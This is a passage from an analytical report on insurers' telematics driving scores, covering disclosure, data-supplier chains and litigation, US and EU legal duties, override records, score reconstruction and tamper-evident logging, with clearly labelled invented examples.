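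Tesla's *Safety Score* page publishes the formula that predicts collisions per million miles from driving data. The score affects monthly premiums, except in California. The company later dropped forward-collision warnings from the formula. Teslarati's *Tesla rolls out latest Safety Score update* calls them a highly criticised factor. Tesla's example shows that an insurer can publish a formula and keep using it, but it doesn't show how many drivers exploit the formula.

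The risk of cheating also depends on what the insurer discloses. Telling a driver about an event last Tuesday does little to help her cheat next week. Publishing a rule that driving 30 mph over the limit can end a policy might encourage someone to drive at 29 over, but customers need to know that rule.

### Trade secrets

In EU law, information is a trade secret if it isn't generally known in the industry, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The time and place of a driver's own journey can hardly qualify, but the weights in a scoring formula might, since an insurer may have spent years collecting the claims data used to set them.

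Detailed explanations could reveal such weights. If a score is a weighted average of five components, a competitor can calculate all the weights from the component scores and totals of five sufficiently different customers. This is a fair objection to giving every customer a full breakdown, though the competitor would still lack the insurer's claims data and the rest of its pricing model. An insurer can reduce the risk by disclosing only how the events that mattered affected the score.

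Under the CJEU's judgment, an insurer that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) suggests that companies prepare a simple explanation in advance, so that they are less likely to have to disclose an algorithm.

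The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal someone else's personal data. On a shared car policy, a detailed notice could show one household member where another had been. The insurer should therefore send journey details to the driver, if it knows who that was, and tell the policyholder only how the journeys affected the score.

### A sample notice

The invented notice below concerns the driver with a score of 58.5, whose app mistook a 50 mph road for a 30 mph side street. The insurer doesn't know about the mistake yet, but the notice gives her enough information to discover it.

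| **Invented notice** | **5 November 2026, case 4471** |
|---|---|
| Our decision | We plan to cancel your policy on 26 November because your driving score is 58.5. Your policy requires at least 60. |
| Event that made the difference | Speeding: our system recorded 48 mph. |
| Time | Tuesday 3 November 2026, 8:14am to 8:15am, UK time |
| Place | Mill Lane, heading north from the station. The app shows the route on a map. |
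| Speed limit we used | 30 mph, from our map supplier's data of June 2026 |
| Effect on your score | Without this event, your score would be 60.5 and we would not cancel your policy. |
| If you think we are wrong | Tap "Dispute this event" in the app, or call or email us with the case number by 19 November. Tell us if the road, speed, speed limit or driver is wrong, or if there was an emergency. A photograph or dashcam footage may help, but you don't need either to ask for a review. |
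| What happens next | A person who did not make this decision, and who can change it, will review your case and reply within 14 days. We will not cancel your policy during the review. |
| Your data | You can download the readings for this journey and a list of all the events in your score from the app. |
| If you still disagree | You can complain to us. If you are unhappy with our answer, or we have not replied within eight weeks, you can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. |

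## Who answers for a score when another company supplied the data or model?

An insurer can send a notice like the invented example only if it has the readings behind the score. If it bought a finished score, it may have only the number and a few standard reasons, while the trip records are in the database of a company the driver has never heard of.

### From a car or phone to a quote

*In re Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection* (2026) gives the fullest public account of such a chain. It is an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia in a lawsuit by drivers against General Motors (GM), Verisk and LexisNexis, and it recounts the drivers' allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. The drivers allege that GM's cars recorded every instance of hard braking, hard acceleration, late-night driving and driving over 80 mph, and that GM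 sold this data to Verisk and LexisNexis with information that identified each customer. Both companies allegedly calculated driving scores and charged insurers for access to their databases. Each allegedly had five of the ten largest insurers as customers by 2022, so a driver with a wrong score might have been given the same score by the next insurer she tried.

The drivers also allege that LexisNexis guaranteed GM a minimum yearly payment if GM supplied data from a certain percentage of the vehicles it sold that year. Such a payment rewards a car maker for supplying data from many cars and gives it little reason to hold back doubtful records.

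Phone data can take a similar route. Texas alleges that Arity, the score supplier owned by the insurer Allstate, paid developers to put its tracking software in their apps. The developers also allegedly licensed users' names, addresses and phone numbers to Arity so that it could match the readings to individuals (Motor1, *Allstate Allegedly Paid Smartphone App Developers to Track You*). Texas also alleges that Allstate bought data from car makers because a phone's movements could not show whether its owner was driving (Claims Journal, *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data*, 2025). If so, an error from either the phone or the car could enter the same database.

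Arity may soon supply road data as well as driving data. CollisionWeek's *Allstate's Arity to Acquire Traffic Data Provider INRIX* (2026) reports an agreement, announced on 16 October, to buy substantially all the assets of INRIX, which provides traffic and road data. If Arity supplies both, a correction to the road data will pass through one less company, but reviewers will lose an independent source for checking the score.

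### Where a correction stops

In a hypothetical example, a driver sells her car in March, but the car maker leaves her name on its connected-car account until June. The new owner drives badly, and the seller's score falls from 71 to 52. She discovers this in July, after one insurer has charged her more and another has refused to cover her.

| Company | What it corrects | What can remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
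| Car maker | Takes her name off the account | The data company has already copied three months of trips |
| Data company | Deletes those trips | The score supplier has already calculated the 52 |
| Score supplier | Recalculates the score as 71 | Both insurers still have the 52 |
| First insurer | Replaces the 52 with 71 | Her premium, unless someone recalculates it |
| Second insurer | Nothing, because nobody has told it | The refusal |

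The error can also come back. If the car maker resends its full history in August without reassigning the old trips, the data company will restore what it deleted in July.

Starting with the insurer has the opposite problem. If the first insurer's reviewer overrides the score and restores the old premium, the supplier will still sell the 52 to the next insurer, because the override applies only at the company that made it. A correction has to start at the source of the error and reach everyone who received the wrong data.

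Under Article 19 of the EU and UK GDPR, a company that corrects or deletes someone's data must tell each recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the company must also say who the recipients are. But Article 19 doesn't itself require an insurer that is told of a correction to recalculate a premium.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A score supplier may argue that it only provides information and that the insurer makes the decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA made this argument about lenders in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to explain the data it held on her and to erase some she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but kept the weights secret and said its customers made the decisions.

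On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, and the lender generally couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

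The judgment concerned the probability that someone would repay a debt, but the same reasoning fits a driving score. An insurer draws strongly on the score if it refuses every applicant who scores below 50, but probably doesn't if the score is one of 30 factors and can change the premium by at most 4%.

Many cases will be harder to classify. The score might add 25% to the premium without affecting whether the driver can get cover. Or an underwriter might examine every file and agree with the score in 97 cases out of 100. The judgment sets no percentage, and agreement alone doesn't prove that she relied on the score, because she might have reached the same conclusion from the trip data.

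A supplier whose score counts as a decision needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. It usually has no contract with the driver, but the contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", so the supplier could argue that the driver's contract with the insurer is enough. If it relies on that exception, it must offer the driver human intervention. The driver may need help from both companies, because only the supplier's reviewer can remove a wrong trip and recalculate the score, and only the insurer's reviewer can reinstate the policy.

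It is also unclear which companies in the chain the judgment covers. A car maker that sells only trip data has produced no score. If an insurer runs a supplier's licensed model on its own computers, the insurer produces the score, so it is the more natural company to hold responsible. Like *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judgment doesn't bind British courts.

### American credit-reporting law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 deals with chains of this kind more directly. It also covers reports that insurers use to decide whether to sell someone personal insurance and at what price. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, explains the roles. A consumer reporting agency regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A furnisher sends information to the agency, and a user requests a report from it.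 In the alleged GM chain, GM is the furnisher, Verisk and LexisNexis are the agencies, and the insurer is the user. An insurer's own records of its dealings with a customer generally aren't a consumer report under the Act, so a driver whose insurer scores her through its own app may have none of the rights below.

An insurer must send an adverse-action notice if it refuses or cancels cover, or charges more, wholly or partly because of a report. In the notice, the insurer must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the driver that she can dispute it and has 60 days to ask for a free copy. If she disputes an item, the agency must tell the furnisher within five business days, and the furnisher must investigate too. The agency has 30 days to finish its reinvestigation, or up to 45 if she sends more information during that time.

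The agency must correct or delete an item that is inaccurate or that it can't verify. This could help a driver who disputes an old harsh-braking event after the car maker has deleted the sensor readings, because she doesn't have to prove that the event never happened. But the agency might accept the car maker's summary as verification, and she would then have to argue that it hadn't investigated reasonably. The agency can restore a deleted event only if the furnisher certifies that it is accurate, and the agency must then tell the driver.

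Some drivers with wrong scores will never receive a notice. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a new customer's price is an "increase" only if it is higher than it would have been without the report. For example, an insurer might charge $1,500 without a driving score and $1,200 with an excellent one. If another person's trips lower a driver's score from excellent and she pays $1,450, the error costs her $250. The insurer doesn't have to send her a notice, because she still pays $50 less than she would with no score.

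Corrections don't automatically reach every insurer either. After a deletion, the driver can ask the agency to notify companies that received her report in the previous six months, but she has to name them. The Act doesn't require those companies to change their prices. The American model law on credit scores mentioned earlier is stricter. If a dispute shows that a customer's credit information was wrong, the insurer must recalculate her premium within 30 days of learning this and refund up to a year's overpayment. States could apply the same rule to driving data.

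### Who accepts the Act, and what they contest

Arity tells consumers that they can get a free yearly copy of their driving report from its subsidiary Arity Services and dispute the report's accuracy under the FCRA. According to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, a person has a file only after agreeing to share driving data both in a partner app and as part of an insurance quote. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Takes Action Against Allstate for Unlawful Data Collection* lists six companies that Texas sued, including three with Arity in their names. If Arity Services tells a driver that it has no file on her, one of the other companies may still have her data.

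In 2026, Arity and the credit-reporting company Experian launched a service that lets insurers use driving data when a customer asks for a quote. It includes people with short driving histories, so it could help a careful new driver who has no record to show. Arity's president calls the data "FCRA compliant", according to BIIA's *Arity Experian Partner on Driving Data Access*, but this is the company's own description, not a regulator's finding. The service also adds another company to the data supply chain. If Experian only passed on Arity's reports and kept no database of them, the Act might treat it as a reseller. A reseller has five business days to decide whether it caused a disputed error, and if it didn't, it must forward the dispute to the agency that supplied the report.

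In the Georgia case, Verisk and LexisNexis argue that the drivers have not adequately alleged inaccuracy, unreasonable procedures, injury or a wilful violation. They do not appear to dispute that they are reporting agencies. On 22 April 2026 the judge let most of the FCRA claims continue.

Nine of the 47 named drivers described specific errors, some in their driving data and some in details such as addresses. One driver's report listed many trips of about a mile or less, each supposedly with several hard stops and accelerations. Twenty-eight claims, which overlap with these, concern other people who drove the same car. The companies answered that insurers assess the risk of a vehicle, not of an individual. The judge was not persuaded, because the reports named individual drivers and would follow them even if different people used their cars.

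All 47 also complained that the reports left out context, such as a collision that the driver braked to avoid. The judge accepted that this could make a report misleading, noting that a driver could get a "high speed" event without breaking the limit. But he ruled that leaving out context could not be a wilful violation, because the law on driving reports is new. Drivers who complain only of missing context therefore have to prove what the report cost them, and can't claim the $100 to $1,000 that the Act allows, without proof of loss, for a wilful violation.

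It may be difficult to prove that a supplier's report raised a premium. One driver alleges that his insurer obtained his LexisNexis report in December 2023 and raised his premium by about $50 a month that same month, although he had had no claim, accident or speeding ticket. These allegations are enough for the lawsuit to continue, but many premiums rose in 2023 for other reasons. The strongest evidence would be the insurer's own calculation of his premium with and without the report. The judge dismissed the FCRA claims of nine drivers who had alleged no injury.

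On 3 March 2026 another federal judge, in Illinois, let an FCRA claim against Arity continue. The drivers allege that Arity reported bus, taxi and roller-coaster rides as their own driving. National Law Review's *MASSIVE WIN FOR PLAINTIFFS* (2026) explains that the judge considered such reports materially misleading if they omitted that the person might not have been driving. He also held that the drivers could not use state consumer-protection law to recover overpaid premiums based on rates filed with a regulator, though they could still seek fixed statutory damages.

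Companies can also use the FCRA to defend themselves. *Allstate can't delete class action over alleged secret app tracking* (Holland, 2026) reports that the Illinois judge dismissed some claims about consent because of Arity's status as a reporting agency. In Georgia, GM calls itself a furnisher and argues that the Act therefore overrides all the state-law claims against it. *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers' Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the judge let several of those claims continue.

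### What the government cases have established

No court in the government cases has found that a driving score was wrong. The cases mainly concern whether companies collected and sold the data lawfully.

| Case | Main allegation | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and GM | GM collected and sold location and driving data without proper consent | Settlement order, final in January 2026 |
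| California and GM | GM illegally sold hundreds of thousands of Californians' data to two brokers | $12.75 million settlement, announced in May 2026 subject to court approval |
| Texas and Allstate, with Arity | The companies collected and sold phone users' data without informed consent | An appeal ruling on pre-trial evidence in November 2026 |

In January 2025 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, announced its case and proposed barring GM from disclosing location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026) dates the final order to 14 January 2026. GM had long since ended Smart Driver, the programme that collected much of the data. It did so less than two months after a New York Times investigation, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell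 driver behavior data for five years* (2026).

The California Attorney General describes GM's data sales as illegal, but the case settled without a trial. Insurance Journal's *GM to pay $12.75 Million to Settle California Driver Privacy Probe* (2026) reports that the settlement includes a five-year ban on such sales. The sales probably affected premiums less in California than elsewhere, because the state bans telematics pricing. Stopping new sales doesn't correct a score that an insurer has already used.

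Allstate says Arity's services comply with the law and that consumers consent, but a Texas court has not yet decided whether this is true. In April 2025 a judge ruled that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over Allstate Corp. or Arity 875, two of the six companies (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow*, 2025). Appeal judges seemed divided about Arity 875 at a hearing in May 2026. On 19 November an appeals court rejected the state's objection to a deposition that Allstate had demanded (Patti, *Allstate May Depose Texas In Driving Data Dispute, Panel Says*, 2026). That ruling concerned only how the parties gather evidence.

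### Insurers, suppliers and their supervisors

The Financial Ombudsman Service usually holds the insurer responsible for its supplier's data, which leaves the driver with only one company to pursue. In Mr F's case, West Bay lost because it couldn't justify the tracking company's readings, and the ombudsman didn't have to decide which of the two had caused the fault. The Service has little choice, since it can make awards against regulated financial firms, and a company that makes tracking devices usually isn't one. A broker can be responsible for its own handling of a dispute, as IGO4 was in Dr A's case.

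EIOPA's Opinion also holds insurers responsible for AI systems they buy. EIOPA expects insurers to get enough information from suppliers and, if a supplier withholds it as a trade secret, to compensate with measures such as contract terms, audits and tests. But the Opinion gives supervisors no new power over a score supplier. When an insurer outsources a function, existing EU law already requires it to ensure that its supervisor can access the supplier's data and premises. A supplier could argue that selling a ready-made score is an ordinary sale, not outsourcing.

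American insurers also keep their legal duties when they buy a model. *Discovery Into Insurers' AI Use Should Stay Proportional* (Zaid, 2026) cites a Texas bulletin from June reminding insurers that decisions supported by AI remain subject to the same laws as any others. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners has also proposed a registry of companies that supply data and models to insurers, so that regulators could deal with those companies directly.

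A registry would help most where many insurers use the same supplier. If 40 insurers buy one score, a regulator who can question only insurers may get 40 second-hand accounts of the same model. A registry would not prove that the score was accurate or give a driver a right to dispute it. The association can't make law, so each state would have to adopt the proposal. The proposal should also keep the insurer fully responsible to the customer. Otherwise, the insurer and the supplier could each tell the customer to complain to the other.

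### What the contract must allow

An insurer that promises its customers human review needs supplier contracts that let its reviewers carry it out. The association's 2023 model bulletin already suggests contract terms that give insurers audit rights and require suppliers to cooperate with regulators. The terms below are based on the failures described above, and the deadlines are suggestions.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to do | What could happen without it |
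|---|---|---|
| Data access | Send the events, readings, map data and source of a disputed score within three days | The reviewer can only ask the supplier whether it stands by its number |
| Version notices | Give 30 days' notice of a change to the model, with old and new scores for the insurer's customers | Drivers fall below the threshold although they drive as before |
| Audit rights | Let an independent auditor recalculate scores that the insurer or auditor selects | The supplier chooses which examples anyone checks |
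| Propagation of corrections | Send a corrected score within five days to every company that received the wrong one, and stop old data from returning | The driver has to repeat the dispute with each insurer |
| Freedom to override | Let the insurer disregard a score or suspend its use without a penalty | A reviewer has authority inside the insurer but not under the contract |

The insurer needs matching duties. When it receives a correction, it should recalculate the premium, reconsider any refusal or cancellation, and tell the driver the result. If the wrong score raised a yearly premium from £1,050 to £1,200 and the correction arrives after eight months, the insurer owes the driver £100 and should charge the lower price for the remaining four months. It should also report errors to the supplier, since a reviewer who corrects only the insurer's copy leaves the source unchanged.

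Version notices matter most for policies with a fixed minimum score. Suppose a supplier starts counting gentler braking as harsh, and every score falls by four points. A driver's score drops from 62 to 58, and her insurer cancels her policy because the minimum is 60. The supplier's data are accurate and the insurer has applied its rule correctly, but her driving hasn't changed. If the insurer had the old and new scores in advance, it could lower the minimum or postpone the change.

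Suppliers have some good reasons to resist. Raw trip data can reveal where someone sleeps or worships, so a supplier should send only the journeys in dispute. Arity may not want to show its model to an insurer that competes with Allstate, and that insurer may not want Arity to see which customers it doubts. An independent auditor who owes confidentiality to both could solve much of this, and several small insurers could share the cost. An insurer that still can't get these terms shouldn't let the supplier's score decide a refusal or cancellation, because its reviewer couldn't check the score.

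## What must the record of a score and its override contain?

An insurer with full access to its supplier's data can still be unable to explain an old decision. A year after a cancellation, the supplier may have replaced its map, the reviewer may have changed jobs and the software may have deleted the trip. Anyone examining the case then has only the records the insurer chose to keep.

### Model documentation, system logs and case records

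Model documentation describes how a company built and tested a scoring system. System logs are entries the software makes automatically, such as the time it calculated a score. A case record covers the decision about one person, including any challenge, the evidence and the reviewer's reasons.

To check an override, an auditor needs the model documentation, the logs and the case record. Suppose an app puts a driver on Mill Lane when she was on a parallel road. The documentation might include a warning that the software can confuse roads less than 20 metres apart, and the auditor needs it to tell whether the software was working as designed. The logs might show that the software chose Mill Lane for this journey. If the reviewer writes that she compared the journey with the map, the logs can also show whether she opened it. The case record is needed to show that the driver sent dashcam footage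 and what the reviewer concluded from it.

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes documentation from logs. Its Recital 71, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), calls for up-to-date technical documentation of a high-risk system's algorithms, data and testing, and for automatic logging throughout the system's lifetime. But *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can satisfy the duty to record without supporting human oversight.

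*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from how people and systems work together, for example when nobody knows who is in charge. It proposes recording who had authority at each point, when a person checked the system, how they corrected errors and who was responsible for the final decision. It illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and a court case about an airline's chatbot, so it doesn't show that such records improve decisions.

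For British insurers, the ICO's draft guidance tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved in a decision, but it doesn't list what the record should contain.

### The invented driver's case record

Existing checklists cover part of what a case record needs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* asks companies for the named reviewer, her authority, what triggers her intervention and how she escalates a problem, and warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. A security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) requires audit logs of certain actions by AI systems to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. An auditor could use those four items to find out who approved a cancellation, but not why.

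The table below fills in a fuller record for the invented driver. Removing the false speeding event now raises her speed component from 45 to 55, rather than to 50 as in the sample notice.

| Field | Invented entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Phone app, version 7.2; journey of 3 November 2026, 08:02 to 08:31 UTC | Finding the original readings |
| Quality flags | Positions accurate only to within 25 metres from 08:14 to 08:15 | Spotting a possible wrong road |
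| Map version | June 2026; Mill Lane, 30 mph | Checking the road and its limit |
| Model version and settings | Version 3.1; speed 40%, braking 20%, phone use 20%, time of day 10%, cornering 10%; last 90 days | Repeating the calculation |
| Event | 48 mph in a 30 mph zone | Identifying what she disputes |
| Original score | Speed 45, braking 60, phone use 75, time of day 65, cornering 70; total 58.5 | Preserving the first result |
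| Threshold and action | Minimum 60; on 5 November the system gave notice of cancellation on 26 November | Linking the score to its consequence |
| Challenge | 7 November, in the app: "I was on the bypass, not Mill Lane" | Checking that the review answered her point |
| Evidence | Her dashcam footage, the stored positions and the map | Letting someone else assess it |
| Reviewer and authority | Reviewer 118, who can correct data and withdraw a cancellation, and took no part in the original decision | Checking her independence and powers |
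| Type of action | Correction | Separating corrections from overrides |
| Rationale | Full text below | Checking her reasoning |
| New result | Speed 55; total 62.5; policy continues | Showing what changed |
| Notice | 12 November, with reasons and how to complain | Checking what the driver learned |
| Downstream corrections | Reviewer told the map-matching team on 12 November; no other company received the score; team is checking 31 other customers' events on Mill Lane | Stopping the error from returning |

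Speed counts for 40% of the score, so adding ten points for speed raises the total by four, from 58.5 to 62.5. The insurer should keep both totals. If it overwrote the old one, an auditor would find a driver with a good score who had received a cancellation notice for no apparent reason.

If the reviewer instead used an override to excuse a speeding trip to hospital, the record would show 58.5 as both the original and the new score, and only the action would change. She would also have to cite the rule that let her make an exception.

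Every timestamp in the record needs a time zone, because a clock change can cause confusion, as it apparently did in Cydney Crean's case. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a draft standard for AI logs from CEN, a European standards organisation, recommends an international time format and some way to determine the zone.

### A rationale that someone else can check

A reviewer might write only "reviewed, approved". Nobody can tell from this whether she approved the driver's challenge or the cancellation, or what she looked at, and she could paste the same two words into every file.

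A useful rationale for the invented case might read:

> The positions between 08:14 and 08:15 could be 25 metres out, and Mill Lane is only 15 metres from the bypass. The dashcam shows the car passing the bypass sign at 08:14. The limit there is 50 mph, so 48 mph was not speeding. I moved this part of the journey to the bypass and recalculated the score.

A second reviewer could watch the footage, measure the distance between the roads and disagree. The rationale also explains why the software made the mistake, which helps the technical team look for similar ones.

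A reviewer who rejects a challenge should explain why the driver's evidence didn't persuade her, so that the driver knows what better evidence would look like. For example, she might write "The footage has no date, and the positions stay within 5 metres of Mill Lane for the whole minute" instead of "The data are accurate".

*Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that stores each approval with the reviewer's identity and any comments, and claims that this puts the AI Act's human oversight requirement into practice. These records can link a decision to the person who approved it, but they can also make a review look more thorough than it was, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" without opening the file leaves nearly the same trace as one who spends an hour on it.

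Insurers may prefer fixed categories, such as "wrong road" or "medical emergency", because they can count them. They can add a few sentences of explanation to a category. A category alone would show that reviewers corrected the recorded road for 40 drivers, but not whether those corrections were right.

### Reconstructing the score

Reconstruction means recomputing a past score from the stored data, model version and settings used at the time. For the invented driver, an auditor would take these steps:

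1. Retrieve the readings for every journey in the 90 days that the score covered, not just the disputed one.
2. Load the June map, version 3.1 of the model and the versions of the software that cleaned the data and detected events.
3. Match the journeys to roads and list the events. The list should include 48 mph on Mill Lane.
4. Recalculate the components and the total: 18 + 12 + 15 + 6.5 + 7 = 58.5.
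5. Apply the minimum of 60, which should again lead to cancellation.
6. Move only the disputed part of the journey to the bypass and repeat the calculation: 22 + 12 + 15 + 6.5 + 7 = 62.5.

If step 4 gives 57.9, the auditor can compare the stored event list and components with the new ones to find where the difference began. A score of 59.96 rounds to 60.0 at one decimal place, so the record must show whether the insurer rounded before or after it applied the minimum.

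A successful reconstruction shows that the software followed its rules, but not that the data were right, so the auditor can reproduce the 58.5 exactly even though it is wrong.

Reconstruction becomes much harder after a supplier updates its map or model. Suppose the auditor repeats the work in March with a February map that shows the two roads more accurately. The software now places the car on the bypass and returns 62.5 at once. The false event no longer appears, and the auditor can't tell whether the old map caused it or the insurer made it up.

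A change to the model causes a different problem. Suppose version 3.2 counts speed and braking for 30% each:

| Data | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| With the false event | 58.5 | 60.0 |
| Without it | 62.5 | 63.0 |

An auditor who had only the new version of the model would conclude that the driver met the minimum even with the false event, and that the insurer therefore had no reason to cancel. The auditor would also think that the event lowered her score by three points when it lowered it by four. If the insurer compared its old 58.5 with the new 63.0, it would attribute 4.5 points to the correction, although half a point came from the new model.

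*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a system for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, flags logs that aren't linked to the system's version. But a version number helps only if somebody still has that version. The supplier contract should require the supplier to keep old models and maps for as long as the insurer could face a dispute, or to deposit copies with a third party. The insurer can also save the section of the map around each disputed event. If the old model is gone, an auditor can still check the arithmetic from the stored components, but not whether the speed component should have been 45.

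Records divided between companies make this worse. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the problem for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. No single log captures the whole decision, because each agent holds part of the evidence. An auditor can face the same problem when a car maker, a data company, a score supplier and an insurer each hold part of the record. A shared reference number for each journey would at least let the auditor match the companies' records.

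A weighted average gives the same answer every time, but some AI systems make random choices. An insurer might use such a system to summarise a driver's explanation. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, argues that the record must then include the random numbers used in the original run. Even with these numbers, a rerun may give a different result, because the output can depend on how the server groups requests.

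Changing one item at a time can also mislead. Suppose an insurer cancels any policy with more than one excessive speeding event, and the record lists three false ones. Removing any one of them leaves two, which is still enough for cancellation, so no single event appears to matter, even though removing all three would keep the policy in force. Mahale finds a related problem in a simple simulated chain of decisions, where the measured effect of a decisive step was exactly zero in about one run in ten. A reviewer should therefore test the disputed events together as well as separately.

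### Detecting later changes

An insurer that loses a dispute might be tempted to alter its records afterwards. In an append-only log, staff can add entries but can't edit or delete old ones, so a reviewer who corrects a score adds a new entry and the original stays.

A hash chain lets others check that nobody has broken this rule. A hash function turns any record into a fixed-length number that serves as its fingerprint. In a chain, each new fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

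h_i = H(record_i, h_(i−1))

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the latest entry, h_(i−1) is the previous fingerprint and h_i is the new one. A toy version of H could add the record to three times the previous fingerprint and keep the last three digits. An insurer that starts from a fingerprint of zero and writes scores without the decimal point might get the results below. In the last two columns, somebody has changed the original score to 48.5 to make the cancellation look better justified.

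| Entry | Record | Fingerprint | Altered record | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 585 | 585 | 485 | 485 |
| Minimum score | 600 | 355 | 600 | 055 |
| Corrected score | 625 | 690 | 625 | 790 |

Changing the first entry changes every fingerprint after it. The forger could get around this toy function by also changing the corrected score to 52.5, which brings the result back to 690. A real function such as SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same result.

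But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate all the fingerprints, and the new chain will look consistent. The insurer can guard against this by regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outsider, which is called external anchoring. If its auditor received 690 on 12 November and the insurer's chain now shows 790 for the same entry, the auditor knows that someone changed the log. If the insurer anchors its log every night, a forger has less than a day to rewrite a new entry unnoticed.

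None of this ensures that the entries are true. If the reviewer writes that she watched the footage when she didn't, the chain will preserve the false claim. It will also preserve a wrong speed limit, and it can't reveal a phone call that nobody recorded. *Traccia* presents fingerprints of inputs and outputs as part of a guarantee that the stored evidence faithfully represents the original interaction, but a faithful record can still contain an input that was wrong from the start.

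CEN's draft standard describes integrity checking as ensuring that log data are accurate, complete and free from tampering. A hash chain helps mainly against tampering, so the insurer still needs independent evidence, such as the dashcam footage, to check that the data are accurate.

### What EU rules require

For motor pricing and other uses that aren't high-risk, EIOPA expects insurers to keep appropriate records of training data, testing data and modelling methods, so that others can reproduce and trace the results. An annex gives eleven examples of records for higher-risk uses, including the reasons for using AI, the data, the code, the model's performance and its security.

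All eleven examples are model documentation. One covers the staff who designed and introduced the model, but none covers an individual decision, a reviewer or an override. The annex also suggests keeping the random seeds used in training, which would help someone rebuild the model. To reconstruct the invented driver's score, an auditor would need the finished model and the driver's data. EIOPA offers the list as an illustration, so an insurer can add records of individual cases.

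For life and health insurance pricing, the main logging duty is in the European Commission's *Article 12* and starts in December 2027 with the other high-risk duties. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These events must help with identifying risks and major changes, and with monitoring the system's performance.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Recording who verified a result would be just as valuable in insurance, but Article 12 doesn't require it there. *ComplianceAtlas* treats an operator's identity and several other fields as mandatory for high-risk systems generally, which goes beyond the text. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*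 notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record and leaves the choice to the company's risk assessment.

| Source | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIOPA's annex | Insurers using AI that isn't high-risk | Examples of model documentation | None given |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Developers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | Six months |
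| AI Act, Article 26 | Insurers using high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | Six months |

Both articles require the logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and both allow other laws to change the minimum. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law keep the logs with the records that this law already requires. Article 19, as reproduced on Artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a similar rule for developers.

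Six months is a short time to keep logs that an insurance dispute may depend on. Mr O complained roughly a year after his cancellation, and by then the logs could legally have been deleted. Mahale points out that logs can expire twenty times sooner than technical documentation, which developers must keep for ten years. An auditor could then have a full description of the model but no record of the person it scored.

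Mahale also reads Article 86, the right to an explanation, as having applied since 2 August 2026. If that is right, a life insurer may have to explain a decision more than a year before the Act requires the logs that could support its explanation.

### Logging standards

The draft international standard would connect system logs with case records better than the Act does. Under the draft, a log entry may include a time, a source, a type of event, the data and a severity level. The draft gives a user's override as an example of an event and includes redress for users among the purposes of logging.

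CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft from May 2026, adapts logging to the AI Act. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of how a system was functioning for an authority or the developer to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An insurer could meet this definition without being able to reconstruct an individual customer's score.

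Neither standard appears to be final. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one had entered consultation, known as the enquiry stage. Mahale gives 20 August as the end of that consultation. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC (2025), announced that AI standards could skip the final vote if the consultation went well, and that comments would be left for the next version. CEN's catalogue still lists 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a companion standard on human oversight as under development, which may matter more for overrides.

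Publication alone won't give companies much legal protection. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows a standard can be presumed to meet the matching duties only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and had it listed in the EU's Official Journal. An insurer can use the drafts as a checklist today, but not as proof of compliance.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

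A record detailed enough to reconstruct a score also includes the routes of journeys that nobody disputes. Data protection law generally requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The law doesn't set a single retention period for telematics data, so each insurer has to justify its own.

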